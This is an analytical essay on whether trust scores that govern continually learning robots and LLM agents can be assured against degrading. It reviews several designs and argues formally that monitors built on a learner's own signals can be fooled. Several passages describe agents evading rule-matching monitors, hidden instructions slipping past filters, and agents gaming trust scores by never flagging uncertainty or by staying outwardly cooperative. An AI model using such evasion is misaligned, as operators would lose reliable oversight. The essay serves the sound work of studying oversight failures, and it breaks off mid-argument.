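# Can trust-based governance of learning be assured against its own degradation?

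## What it means for trust to govern learning

Trust-based governance of learning uses a computed estimate of reliability to control how much a machine learns from new experience, or what the machine may do once it has learned. It matters because some machines keep learning while in use, and they can change for the worse. For example, a robot arm that restocks shop shelves might keep training as it works, with a safeguard that slows the training when the arm's predictions of how well the job is going become erratic. This limits the damage from a faulty camera, because the arm learns little while the camera is faulty. But the predictions come from the same training that the safeguard is meant to control. If months of training have also changed what counts as erratic, the safeguard may no longer slow the training at the right moments.

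Most deployed systems do not keep learning. Engineers train a system, freeze it when they deploy it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped too far. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this practice "train-then-fix" in *Position*. They argue that a system that still receives feedback after deployment should keep learning from it, because joints wear, demand shifts and no finite training period covers everything the system will meet. Some robot makers have begun to do this. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including grocery restocking. They used the robots' pooled attempts and occasional human corrections to update one shared control program, which they sent back to the fleet. The average success rate reached 95 per cent.

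The safeguard is based on *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026), which proposes lowering a trust score when prediction errors become more scattered and slowing training as the score falls. The paper tests the idea only in simulation, and the controller in its reported experiments reacted to falls in reward rather than to scattered prediction errors. The shop robot is therefore a hypothetical example.

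### How the arm learns

A neural network stores what it has learned in *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it. Behdin and colleagues give a toy example with 64 parameters, while a robot's control program has many millions. The parameters determine the *policy*, the rule that turns camera images and instructions into movements. An *update* is a small change to the parameters after some experience. A *loss* measures how far an output was from its target, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. A *reward* measures how well the task went. Wang and colleagues use the simplest kind, which is 1 when an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise. The *learning rate* sets the size of each update. At a high rate, a few hours of bad experience can change much of the policy, while at a rate of zero the robot keeps working but learns nothing.

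A reward that arrives only at the end of a task gives little guidance about the steps on the way, so training also produces a running prediction of future reward. With a reward of 1 for success, that prediction is roughly the chance that the present attempt will succeed. The *temporal-difference error* is the gap between successive predictions, after a correction for any reward that arrived in between:

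δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the prediction in the earlier situation, V(s′) is the prediction in the next one, r is the reward between them, and γ is a discount factor, at or just below 1, that makes later reward count for less. Suppose the prediction is 0.8 as the gripper closes on a packet and drops to 0.5 when the packet slips. No reward has arrived, so with γ at 1 the error is −0.3, and training moves the earlier prediction towards the later one. Small errors mean that successive predictions are consistent. The arm's predictions become erratic in the sense that the variance of these errors rises as they swing between large positive and large negative values.

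### The governor and its parts

The *learner* is the system whose parameters, memory or instructions change with experience, here the arm's policy and reward predictor. A software agent that keeps notes for itself or rewrites its own instructions is also a learner, even if its parameters stay fixed. The *governor* is the whole layer that controls whether, how fast or within what limits the learner may change or act.

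Inside the governor, a *monitor* measures the learner or its effects. On the arm, it computes the variance of recent temporal-difference errors. The governor uses these measurements to compute a *trust estimate*, a number or grade representing how far people can rely on the learner or its data. A *regulator* then acts on the estimate. On the arm, it reduces the learning rate when trust is low.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose this division in *Learning to Trust Experience*, which has the same first author as the self-doubt proposal. They also require the trust estimate to change more slowly than the learner's parameters, so that a brief disturbance does not shift it sharply.

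The variance of prediction errors, unlike a shop assistant's count of packets on the floor, is an *internal signal*, meaning that the learner's own computation or training produces it. Both papers treat this as an advantage, because an internal signal remains available when outside feedback is corrupt or missing. The signal's internal origin is also why the opening question matters. The self-doubt design compares the present variance with a running average of past variance, so both the measurement and the standard come from the learner's own history.

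### Gating learning and gating authority

Trust may control *further learning*, meaning how much an experience changes the parameters, as it does in the arm's safeguard. Designers disagree on whether signs of trouble should lead to less change or more. The self-doubt proposal lowers the learning rate. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) uses one failure signal to adjust both the trust placed in a specialist sub-program and the effort put into finding alternatives, and a failing agent searches more widely. The right response depends on whether the trouble comes from the data or from what the learner has already learned.

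Trust may also gate the learner's *authority*, meaning what it is allowed to do. A shop might let the arm handle glass bottles only while trust stays above a threshold. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose this for groups of agents built on large language models. Each capability, such as calling a tool or writing to a file, has its own threshold. The controller recomputes trust at every step and withdraws permission for a capability when trust falls below its threshold.

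A wrong decision about authority lets a harmful act through, but the controller can withdraw the permission before the next one. A wrong decision about learning changes the parameters, and the change stays until someone restores an earlier version or later training happens to undo it. Restricting either authority or learning does not restrict the other. A robot arm whose learning rate has been set to zero still acts on everything it learned earlier, including whatever it learned wrongly, and an arm that is no longer allowed to touch glass can still learn from bad data about cardboard boxes.

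Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, take the separation furthest. In their design, an agent's memory, parameters and skills may change without limit, while a frozen gate checks the effect of every proposed action against a ceiling that only the human operator can raise. Such a ceiling is a *boundary*, a fixed rule about permitted effects that the system enforces whatever the agent has learned. A boundary needs no trust estimate, but it does not control the quality of the learning, so an agent inside it may become useless, or bad at its job in ways the boundary does not cover.

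### Whether the learner is reliable, and whether the estimate is

Suppose that in March the arm's trust estimate is 0.9 and the arm completes 95 of every 100 restocking jobs without breakage. By June it completes only 70. The learner has become worse, but the governor is still working if the trust estimate has fallen to match. If the estimate is still 0.9, the governor has failed too. *Degradation* is this second kind of failure, a decline over time in how well the trust estimate tracks the property it represents. It also occurs when the arm improves but the estimate falls, so that the governor restricts learning that would have been useful.

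To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to compare the figure of 0.9 with breakages counted by other means. The ride-hailing company Lyft faced a similar problem when it introduced a matching algorithm that learned in service. Its engineers, quoted by Behdin and colleagues, said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". They alternated between policies in live operation to measure what the new one did before they extended it worldwide.

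*Learning to Trust Experience* describes an experiment in which a network's accuracy improved without a matching change in an internal signal. The experimenters trained a small network to sort items into ten classes and gave it systematically wrong labels for two of them during the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps. After they restored the correct labels, accuracy on clean test items rose to about 98 per cent. The entropy of the network's outputs, which is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class, fell during the misleading phase and did not rise again afterwards. The experimenters interpret this as lasting damage to the network's beliefs, but entropy also falls in ordinary training as outputs sharpen, so it may not indicate damage. It is safer to conclude only that restoring the correct labels greatly improved accuracy but produced no visible reset in entropy.

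Nipu and colleagues describe a more dangerous mismatch, in which a compromised agent stays cooperative while the accuracy of its reports collapses. A controller that monitors only behaviour will keep trust in the agent high and leave the agent's permissions in place.

### Three strengths of guarantee

People who call a system "assured" may mean any of three things. The strongest is an *invariant*, a property that holds in every run under stated assumptions. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define their highest safety level this way, with the robot satisfying each constraint at every time step. For example, if a gripper's motor cannot physically exceed a certain force, the gripper will stay within that limit whatever its policy has learned, as long as nobody changes the motor. Brunke and colleagues note that all safety guarantees can come only from the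 assumptions and structure that engineers build into the problem statement.

Qin and colleagues call the confinement of their agent an invariant, but their main theorem only bounds a probability. It assumes that the learned parts of the system cannot write to the gate. The chance that the agent ever exceeds its authority is then at most the sum of three terms: one for an error by the verifier that checks proposed actions, one for a bypass of the gate, and one for an undetected substitution of the frozen rules. The first term vanishes only if the verifier is *sound*, which means that it never approves an action that breaks the rule, though it may refuse harmless ones. Qin and colleagues concede that building such a verifier for open-ended actions, such as shell commands, is an unsolved problem. Their result is attractive because the bound stays the same however mistaken the agent's own learned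 principles are.

A *bound on the probability of error* asks for less. In the middle level of Brunke and colleagues' scale, the robot satisfies a constraint with at least a stated probability. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, aim at a weaker statistical form:

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here δ is a small probability, unrelated to the temporal-difference error. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, the claim is that the error rate is at most 1 per cent, and that the procedure used to reach this bound gets it wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Bensalem and colleagues consider an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice for systems with learned components, because the environment is too uncertain.

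*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that keeping to a safety budget on average does not protect any single run. For example, a fleet can average one broken bottle per robot per day while one of its robots breaks ten.

The weakest of the three is a *record of tests passed*. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports such a record for a policy that 96 robots trained together. On robots that had supplied no training data, the policy packed phones successfully in 118 of 120 trials (98.3 per cent). If those trials were independent and typical of later use, a standard calculation would turn the record into a bound, putting the true failure rate below about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the bound would apply to the policy the experimenters tested, and a robot that keeps training will soon be running a different one.

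Records can also be less reliable than they seem. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined the scores of five software-agent configurations on 108 tasks. Every model had some passing runs with no traceable computation behind the answer, and between 18 and 46 per cent of tasks moved between score bands over five repeats.

Brunke and colleagues' own lowest level covers systems that merely encourage safety, for instance through a penalty during training. It therefore describes how a system was designed without providing evidence about whether the resulting system is safe.

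For the shop robot, "assured against degradation" could mean that the trust estimate cannot drift from the true breakage rate in any run that meets the assumptions. It could mean that the chance of the estimate drifting by more than a set amount within a set period is below a set limit. Or it could mean that nobody saw the estimate drift during the trials.

### The question

The question of assurance involves a learner that keeps changing, a governor that computes trust at least partly from signals the learning changes, and a property people care about, such as the rate at which the arm works without breakage. Can anyone show in advance, at one of these strengths, that the trust estimate will keep tracking the property while learning continues? If not, can something other than the estimate keep the harm within limits once the estimate is wrong?

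The question is open. Its central point is whether the governor's source of information stays good, and existing designs tend to start by assuming, reasonably, that it does. Nipu and colleagues prove that their controller revokes high-risk permissions when an agent's reliability collapses, provided that each dimension of trust has a check whose signal is "noisy but informative". *Learning to Trust Experience* assumes that the learner's internal dynamics carry information about which experiences are credible, and makes no claim about adaptive adversaries, where those dynamics may carry none. Behdin and colleagues restrict their case for continual learning to settings in which the feedback "can be trusted".

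Parts of an answer lie in fields whose researchers seldom cite one another. Machine learning researchers have studied how monitors lose accuracy as data change. Control theory covers feedback loops and the conditions under which a system stays inside a safe region. Logic provides results on what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. Epistemologists have long argued over whether a source of belief can certify itself. AI safety and computer security provide methods for containing a system whose internal workings nobody trusts.

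## How trust estimates are computed and used

A governor can be no more accurate than the rule that turns its monitor's measurements into a trust estimate. Four published designs describe such a rule in enough detail to follow step by step. Two of them, both from the China Mobile Research Institute, use trust to control how much a simulated robot learns. The other two, Governance-as-a-Service (which calls its score the Trust Factor) and the Progressive Trust draft, compute trust scores from a record of software agents' past behaviour and use them to control what those agents may do.

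### Weighting each experience

In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang and colleagues present the Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework for a learner that cannot tell which of its experiences are reliable. In their model, each experience has a hidden reliability of 1 or 0, a misleading experience may look identical to a rare but truthful one, and the learner's behaviour influences what it experiences next. They argue that the latest reward or loss may therefore not be enough to judge reliability, because reliable feedback can vary widely while false feedback can be perfectly consistent. They support this with an intuition rather than a proof, and list a formal analysis as future work.

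Ordinary training moves the parameters θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss L on the latest experience u. The framework multiplies that step by a trust weight w between 0 and 1:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · w(u) · ∇L(u; θ(t))

Here η is the learning rate and ∇L, the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When w is 1, the learner trains as usual. When w is 0.3, the update is 30 per cent of its usual size, and when w is 0, the learner learns nothing from the experience. Each experience has its own weight, so in principle the shop robot could learn fully from a morning's work and give less weight to an afternoon when its camera was dirty.

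The monitor computes three descriptors of learning. *Policy drift* is how far the policy's choices shift from one update to the next. *Action consensus* is how consistently the policy prefers the same action over time. *Entropy variance* is how much the policy's uncertainty over actions fluctuates. Zhang and colleagues assume that learning is orderly when the experience is sound and that misleading experience disturbs it.

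The program turns the descriptors into a weight, w, by fitting a two-component Gaussian mixture to the 50 most recent updates. The mixture treats the measurements as coming from two overlapping bell-shaped groups and estimates where each group lies. One group counts as "stable", and w is the estimated probability that an experience belongs to it. The program refits the mixture every 1,000 simulation steps. Fitting two components normally produces two groups whatever the data, so some experience is likely to get a low weight even when every reward is true. A low weight also makes the next update smaller, which reduces the drift that the monitor then measures.

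The main test used HalfCheetah-v4, a standard simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to run. Zhang and colleagues trained it with and without the trust weight, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can move the policy. At each step, they had a 30 per cent chance of replacing the true reward with a random number. Each version trained for 300,000 steps from five random starting conditions, or *seeds*. The mean *return*, the total reward in an episode, was 854.4 with the trust weight and 804.6 without it. The worst case was 633.5 with the weight and 383.1 without.

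The difference in means, about 50, is small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviations are 103.3 and 136.6, and if these describe the spread across five seeds, the difference has a standard error of about 77. The worst-case figures look more impressive, but each is a single extreme value from a handful of runs. It is also unclear which evaluations were averaged, because the same numbers appear under one caption as results from the final evaluation and under another as results from the last ten.

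The corruption in this test was also milder than the problem the framework is meant to solve, because it added noise without steering the learner towards a wrong goal. If r is the true reward and m is the average of the random replacements, the learner receives 0.7r + 0.3m on average. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so policies rank the same by average corrupted reward as by true reward.

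An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, raises a further doubt. With policy drift as the only descriptor, the mean return was 836.5 and the worst case was 710.7. Adding entropy variance raised the mean by 18 but lowered the worst case by 77. The simpler monitor therefore did better on the worst case, the measure where the trust weight helped most. Nobody tested action consensus separately.

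A test with structured corruption gives the method its best support. The experimenters replaced rewards, again with a probability of 30 per cent, but only while the simulated figure was in a certain region of its possible states. Because this dilutes the reward in only that region, it can change which policy looks best. Mean return was 1,914.3 (standard deviation 158.4) with the trust weight and 1,054.0 (181.6) without it. The gap is far too large to attribute to differences between seeds, but it comes from one task, and no ablation shows which descriptor produced it. Zhang and colleagues also report improvements on a walking task and a robot-arm task, without giving figures.

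Plots of the trust estimate show how it responded to three kinds of disturbance. When rewards were corrupted in the middle of training, mean trust fell to a lower level, stayed there, and rose again after the corruption ended. Under unbiased noise, trust built up gradually to a moderate or high level. When the sign of every reward was reversed for the first 30 per cent of training, trust was low at first and rose after the true rewards returned.

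The result with reversed rewards is hard to interpret. Policies tend to change quickly early in training whatever the reward, and trust also took time to build up in the run with unbiased noise, where the rewards were not misleading. The learning rate shrank steadily by design in all these runs, and smaller updates mean less policy drift, so trust could rise late in training without any improvement in the rewards. Comparison with a run that used true rewards throughout would help separate these effects.

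The same difficulty affects the study of wrong labels, in which a small network trained on false labels for two of ten classes before the correct labels returned. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the entropy of the network's outputs could identify steps from the misleading phase. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step from the misleading phase has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen step from the clean phase. Entropy scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

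However, the biased phase was also the first 30 per cent of training. Entropy falls in ordinary training too, so it would tend to separate early steps from late ones even if every label were correct. If it fell at every step, the AUROC would be 1 without any bias. The obvious control is a second network trained on correct labels throughout, with its steps divided at the same point. Zhang and colleagues report no such run, so training time alone could explain the AUROC of 0.81. The regulator was also switched off, so the study did not test whether trust would have improved the learning.

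### Slowing the whole learner

*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, the basis for the shop robot's safeguard, uses one trust score for the whole learner. Zhang and colleagues call it *meta-trust*. At each training iteration, the monitor computes v(t), the variance of the recent temporal-difference errors, and updates a running average of it:

v̄(t) = (1 − β) · v̄(t−1) + β · v(t)

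The constant β sets how quickly the average follows new values. Trust rises by 0.02 if the current variance is below the average and falls by 0.05 otherwise. The score stays between 0 and 1, so it can fall from full trust to none in 20 iterations and needs at least 50 to recover fully. Zhang and colleagues chose this asymmetry on the principle that trust should be easier to lose than to regain.

The rule responds to the direction of change, not the size of the variance. If the variance is above its average as often as below it, trust loses 0.015 per iteration on average and drifts towards zero. Trust holds steady if the variance is below its average in five iterations out of seven. A variance that is usually low with occasional spikes would meet that condition, but an exactly constant one would not, however small it was.

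The regulator multiplies the base learning rate by a factor c, which depends on trust through a function that Zhang and colleagues leave unspecified. They add what they call a fail-safe, which caps c at 1 when trust is below a set threshold. This only prevents the learning rate from rising above its base value. It still allows a learner with no trust at all to keep training at the full base rate, so any slowing has to come from the unspecified function.

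The variance depends on outside feedback because the temporal-difference error includes the reward r, so a corrupted reward directly affects the measurement. Random corruption increases the variance, which may help the monitor detect it, but consistent false rewards do not produce this warning sign.

To test the controller, Zhang and colleagues again trained HalfCheetah, this time for 120,000 steps with five seeds. They added a random number between −10 and 10 to the reward at half of the steps, on average. The learner with meta-trust reached a mean return of 61.59, compared with 29.50 for the best of the main alternatives, which adjusted its learning rate using gradient statistics. One of the five meta-trust runs collapsed, compared with two of five for that alternative.

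The evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. With five seeds, the reported average of the worst 20 per cent of runs is just the single worst run. It was −26.29 with meta-trust, −6.81 with the adaptive alternative and −15.90 for the learner with no controller. In a second comparison, when corruption was steady, mean return was lower with the controller (88.52) than without it (127.41). When the chance of corruption rose from 20 to 60 per cent during training, the controller improved the mean only from 18.63 to 21.39, but it raised the worst run from −41.69 to −0.04.

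Zhang and colleagues tried a variant in which trust could fall but never recover. Its mean return was −43.91 and its worst run was −242.04, well below the learner with no controller. Permanent caution therefore gave no protection in this simulation, which matters for any governor that responds to trouble by slowing down. They did not test whether another signal would have worked as well as the variance, reasoning that removing the variance would leave the framework unable to monitor its own stability.

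Zhang and colleagues also tested a symmetric rule, under which trust rises and falls by the same 0.03. Mean return fell to 29.61, and two of the five runs collapsed instead of one, but the worst return improved from −26.29 to −10.00. They attribute the lower mean to trust collapsing and staying low. Yet for any sequence of measurements, the symmetric rule keeps trust at least as high as the asymmetric one, because it adds more when the variance is below its average and subtracts less when it is above. Their explanation can therefore hold only if the symmetric rule also changed the variance in a way that lowered trust, and they report no trust measurements for this variant.

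All these comparisons use five seeds, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synthetic corruption on simulated control tasks. The learner with no controller averaged −6.30 in the first comparison and 127.41 in the second, although both used steady corruption on the same task. Given a difference that large, the controller's lead of 32 over the adaptive alternative is weak evidence that it helps.

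### Scoring agents by the rules they break

A governor that controls authority has to judge actions instead of updates. *Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) places a checking layer between agents built on large language models and everything they can affect. Without inspecting the agents' internals, the layer compares each proposed action with written rules, then allows the action, issues a warning, blocks it or refers it to a human.

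The rules are of three types. *Coercive* rules are hard limits, such as a ban on any trade that puts more than 5 per cent of a portfolio into one position. *Normative* rules cover ethical or procedural standards, such as a limit of 50 trades a day in one asset. *Mimetic* rules cover good practice, such as supporting a claim with evidence. The Trust Factor combines the agent's violations of each type:

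TF = α(1 − Vn/N) + β(1 − Vc/N) + γ(1 − Vm/N) − δS

Vn, Vc and Vm are the numbers of normative, coercive and mimetic violations, and N is the number of actions the agent has taken. S is the total severity of past violations, with recent ones counted more heavily. The other letters are weights that the operator chooses.

The appendix to the same paper has a different formula, in which α now belongs to coercive violations and β to normative ones:

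TF = 1 − (αVc + βVn + γVm + δS)/(N + ε)

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. The important change is that N now divides the severity term as well. Suppose a trading agent takes 1,000 actions without a violation and then breaks a hard limit with a severity of 0.9. With the weights Gaurav and colleagues recommend for trading (0.9 for coercive violations and 0.6 for severity), the appendix's formula lowers trust by about 0.001, while the main text's formula lowers it by about 0.54. Gaurav and colleagues say they include severity so that a single grave offence will count, but under the appendix's formula a long clean record almost cancels the offence's effect.

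It is unclear which formula produced the reported scores. The appendix gives the Trust Factor a range from 0 to 1, yet the mean scores for agents that wrote essays run from about 1.3 to 2.3. The highest of these also exceed 1.7, the main formula's maximum at the recommended essay weights. The treatment of coercive violations is also inconsistent. In the main text, the layer blocks every such violation regardless of the agent's trust, but in the appendix's decision table, a high-trust agent that commits one receives only a warning.

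The trading simulation shows that the trust score may reveal little about behaviour. Agents without a governor had the highest mean trust, 0.727, because nothing checked their trades. When active, the governor blocked 33 of 42 trades, all for exceeding the position limit, and mean trust was 0.673. The experimenters then injected trades that deliberately broke the rules. The governor blocked 693 trades and let 12 through, some with a warning, and mean trust was 0.639. The share of blocked trades rose from 79 to about 98 per cent, while trust fell by only 0.034. The fixed rules kept the bad trades out, and an operator watching only the trust score would hardly have noticed the difference.

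Gaurav and colleagues also compare their system with other filters. They report that 95 per cent of the actions it blocked were harmful (a precision of 0.95) and that it caught 90 per cent of the harmful actions (a recall of 0.90). OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.85. Gaurav and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the memory of past trust, but they did not run their rules without the Trust Factor, so its contribution is unknown. The moderation service is also a weak comparison for trading, since it screens for categories such as hate and violence and has no rule about position size.

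The score depends on violations detected by pattern-matching rules. The published example of a rule against hate speech looks for the words "racist", "hate" and "discriminate", so an essay that condemns discrimination could break it while a carefully worded insult could pass. In adversarial tests with 100 inputs of each kind, the rules missed 40 per cent of hidden instructions, 35 per cent of ambiguous requests and 50 per cent of falsely compliant messages. After the experimenters improved the rules, these rates fell to 10, 15 and 20 per cent, but the retest used the same inputs that had exposed the weaknesses. Each undetected violation is also recorded as a clean action, which increases N and so tends to raise the agent's trust.

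None of these simulations involved an agent that learns from the governor's decisions, so the results do not show whether the Trust Factor would stay accurate once agents had adapted to it. Gaurav and colleagues suggest such learning as future work.

### Scoring agents across many sessions

Sato's (2026) *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* models trust in a software agent on the way a new employee earns responsibility. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. The task force had not assigned it to a publication stream when Sato published the June 2026 revision. Another revision followed in September.

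In the design, a governing component checks every action an agent proposes against the operator's policy. It signs a log of the outcomes that the agent cannot alter. From this log it computes five scores between 0 and 1, each starting at 0.5:

- *Self-assessment* compares the confidence that the agent declares before an action with the policy check. A declared confidence of 0.8 or more raises the score strongly if the policy permits the action and lowers it strongly if the policy refuses.
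- *Judgment* measures whether the agent asks for human help at the right moments. A request that leads the human to stop the action counts strongly in its favour, while one that the human approves within 30 seconds counts slightly against it.
- *Effectiveness* is the share of sessions in which the agent reaches its declared goal, with more weight for long sessions.
- *Precision* falls as the agent has to reverse more of its own actions, and reaches zero when it reverses 5 per cent of them.
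- *Adaptability* rises when the agent follows a refusal with a revised attempt that succeeds.

A weighted average combines the five scores, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 in that order. Sato forbids operators to base any automated change of authority on this average alone. The governing component can recommend more authority only if all five scores pass their thresholds, each rests on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the agent has had no strongly negative event in the past 30 days. A human must then approve the increase, and operators cannot turn off this requirement.

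The signed log protects the record from forgery, but the agent still chooses much of what goes into it. The problem is clearest in the judgment score, where the governing component counts a failure to ask for help only when the agent has itself flagged uncertainty. An agent that never flags uncertainty and never asks for help neither lowers nor raises its score. The self-assessment score compares the agent's confidence with whether an action was permitted, not with its results, so an agent that confidently takes a permitted action with bad consequences improves its score. Sato considers two ways to manipulate the scores, declaring low confidence before likely refusals and asking for help with trivial decisions, and sets the scoring so that neither benefits the agent.

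Sato gives a worked example of a travel-booking agent with illustrative values, but reports no experiment. The example does not always follow the draft's rules. After ten sessions, the agent has reversed one of 47 actions. The draft's formula gives a precision score of 0.57 for this, but the example lists 0.90. After 30 sessions, the agent's judgment score of 0.88 is based on only three or four requests for help, yet the example treats the minimum of 20 sessions as met, and a human raises the agent's authority.

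Old evidence loses weight with time. If an agent is inactive, each score moves back towards 0.5, covering at least half the distance within 30 to 60 days, depending on the score. This decay would matter for an idle learner, but an agent in constant use can change through retraining without triggering it, because every new event restarts the inactivity period. The draft is also inconsistent about bad records, since one rule forbids a score from rising without new evidence and another lets a score below 0.5 rise during inactivity.

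Operators may automate the least urgent reductions in an agent's authority, but a reduction that follows a strongly negative event must wait for a human. An agent could therefore keep its authority for some time after the most serious evidence against it. Despite the approval rule, Sato lets operators loosen controls on an agent within limits that a human has already granted. They can write policies that automatically open access to sensitive data when the agent's scores are high enough, and they can reduce how often a human must confirm its actions.

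### The four designs compared

| Design | What the monitor measures | What trust controls | Whether the learner can change the measurement | What the authors disclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor-Trust-Regulator, Zhang and colleagues | Policy drift, action consensus, entropy variance | Weight of each experience in training | Yes, every update changes the policy that the monitor measures | That the design is optimal, or that it works against adaptive adversaries |
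| Meta-trust, Zhang and colleagues | Variance of temporal-difference errors | Learning rate | Yes, training changes the predictions that produce the errors | That the variance is a formal measure of stability |
| Trust Factor, Gaurav and colleagues | Rule violations found by pattern matching | Whether the layer allows, warns about, blocks or refers an action | Yes, by breaking fewer rules or by evading the patterns | That the system aligns agents' internal behaviour |
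| Progressive Trust, Sato | Five scores from a signed log of actions | Recommendations about authority, and access within granted limits | It cannot edit the log, but it chooses its declared confidence and its requests for help | That a high score guarantees good behaviour, especially in a new setting |

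## The circularity argument, premise by premise

In each of the four designs, the learner can change at least part of what the monitor measures. This suggests that no such governor can be assured, because the process it controls also produces its evidence. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The governor acts only on its trust estimate.
2. The trust estimate is a function of certain measurements.
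3. Learning changes those measurements for reasons other than a change in trustworthiness.
4. Learning can reach an untrustworthy state whose measurements match those of a trustworthy state.
5. Therefore, no rule that uses these measurements alone can guarantee both few false approvals and few false refusals.

"Trustworthy" means having whatever property the operator cares about, such as the shop robot breaking something on fewer than 5 in 100 jobs. A *false approval* lets an untrustworthy learner carry on, and a *false refusal* holds back a trustworthy one. The conclusion is about avoiding both errors together. Avoiding just one is easy, since a governor that refuses everything never makes a false approval.

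### What the governor has to go on

Some governors act only on a trust estimate. In the two designs from the China Mobile Research Institute, that estimate is the only connection between the monitor and the learner. But Governance-as-a-Service adds hard limits, and Progressive Trust adds human approval.

The argument applies just as well to a governor with a longer list of measurements, so extra inputs alone do not defeat it. A manager adds a measurement by walking to the shelves and counting the broken bottles, but not by approving an increase after reading only the five Progressive Trust scores.

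It is hard to deny that the estimate is a function of measurements, since a program computes it. But the function can be elaborate, and designers hope that this will help. Zhang and colleagues' *Learning to Trust Experience* relies on evidence gathered slowly from the learner's own dynamics and rules out external labels because they would violate the premise of autonomy. However, a slow average is still a function of the learner's history. If two histories are identical, every average, trend and cluster computed from them is identical too. Slow evidence therefore helps only when misleading experience leaves some trace in the history. It apparently did in the paper's simulation of belief formation, where beliefs settled on the true value with the trust mechanism and kept oscillating without it.

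The third premise holds in ordinary training, where output entropy and update size can both fall regardless of data quality. The conclusion does not strictly need this premise, since it follows if a trustworthy and an untrustworthy state can produce the same measurements. The premise does explain degradation, because a threshold that separated good learners from bad ones when engineers set it may stop doing so after months of training, even if nobody has changed it.

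### The two-point bound

Measurements are noisy, so two states will rarely match exactly, and the argument needs a way to say how closely they match. Let P be the probability distribution of the governor's measurements when the learner is untrustworthy, and Q the distribution when it is trustworthy. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set A of possible readings:

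TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Any fixed rule amounts to choosing a set A of readings on which the governor approves. Its false approval rate is P(A), the chance that an untrustworthy learner produces a reading in that set. Its false refusal rate is 1 − Q(A). Adding the two gives:

P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

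The inequality holds because Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the largest such difference. A rule that decides some readings at random is a mixture of fixed rules, so the same bound applies. This is a standard result in hypothesis testing. The best rule reaches the bound by approving exactly the readings that are more probable under Q than under P.

Suppose a monitor reports either "calm" or "erratic". An untrustworthy arm produces a calm reading 80 per cent of the time and a trustworthy one 90 per cent of the time, so the distance is 0.1. A governor that approves on calm readings wrongly approves 80 per cent of untrustworthy arms and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of trustworthy ones. The two rates sum to 0.9, and no other rule gives a lower sum. Keeping both rates at or below 5 per cent would require a distance of at least 0.9.

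P and Q describe everything the governor uses, which may be a long record rather than a single reading. If the governor collected 100 independent readings from the same arm and approved when at least 86 were calm, its error rates would fall to about 8 and 7 per cent. A small difference can therefore be enough if it persists while the governor gathers data. This limits the argument, although a learner that changes between readings does not supply 100 samples from one state. If the distance over the whole record is exactly zero, more readings of the same kind never help.

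An operator might reply that if only 1 in 100 learners goes wrong in this undetectable way, approving all of them is right 99 times in 100. But the operator must have learned that figure by comparing other learners with the truth, because it can't be worked out from the readings. And when a faulty learner would give the same readings as a sound one, normal readings leave the chance that any particular learner is faulty at 1 in 100.

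### A steadily biased signal

A simple learner shows how such a match can arise. The true value of some quantity is 0, but the feedback always reports 1. The learner's estimate θ starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the feedback at each step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 · (1 − θ(t))

After t steps the estimate is 1 − 0.9^t. The learner can compute its error against the feedback but not against the truth.

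| Step | Estimate | Error against the feedback | Real error if the truth is 0 | Real error if the truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.349 |
| 25 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0.928 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The learner started with the right answer, and training moved it almost as far from that answer as the feedback could. Yet every sign of stability improved. The visible error shrank by a factor of nearly 200, and the size of the updates fell from 0.1 to less than 0.001. A trust score based on stability would therefore be high. Under the meta-trust rule, for instance, the steady fall in error variance would raise a score from 0.5 to its maximum in 25 updates.

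Suppose instead that the truth is 1 and the feedback is accurate. The learner receives the same feedback, makes the same updates and ends with the same estimate, which this time is nearly right. The measurements are identical in both worlds at every step, so the error rates of any rule that uses them to tell the worlds apart sum to at least 1. The same holds if the feedback contains random noise with the same distribution in both worlds.

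### Learning that settles in the wrong place

The example is a special case of a result by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, a preprint whose first author also led the two China Mobile trust designs. In their minimal model, a persistent bias b(t) distorts each step of training:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (∇L(θ(t)) + b(t))

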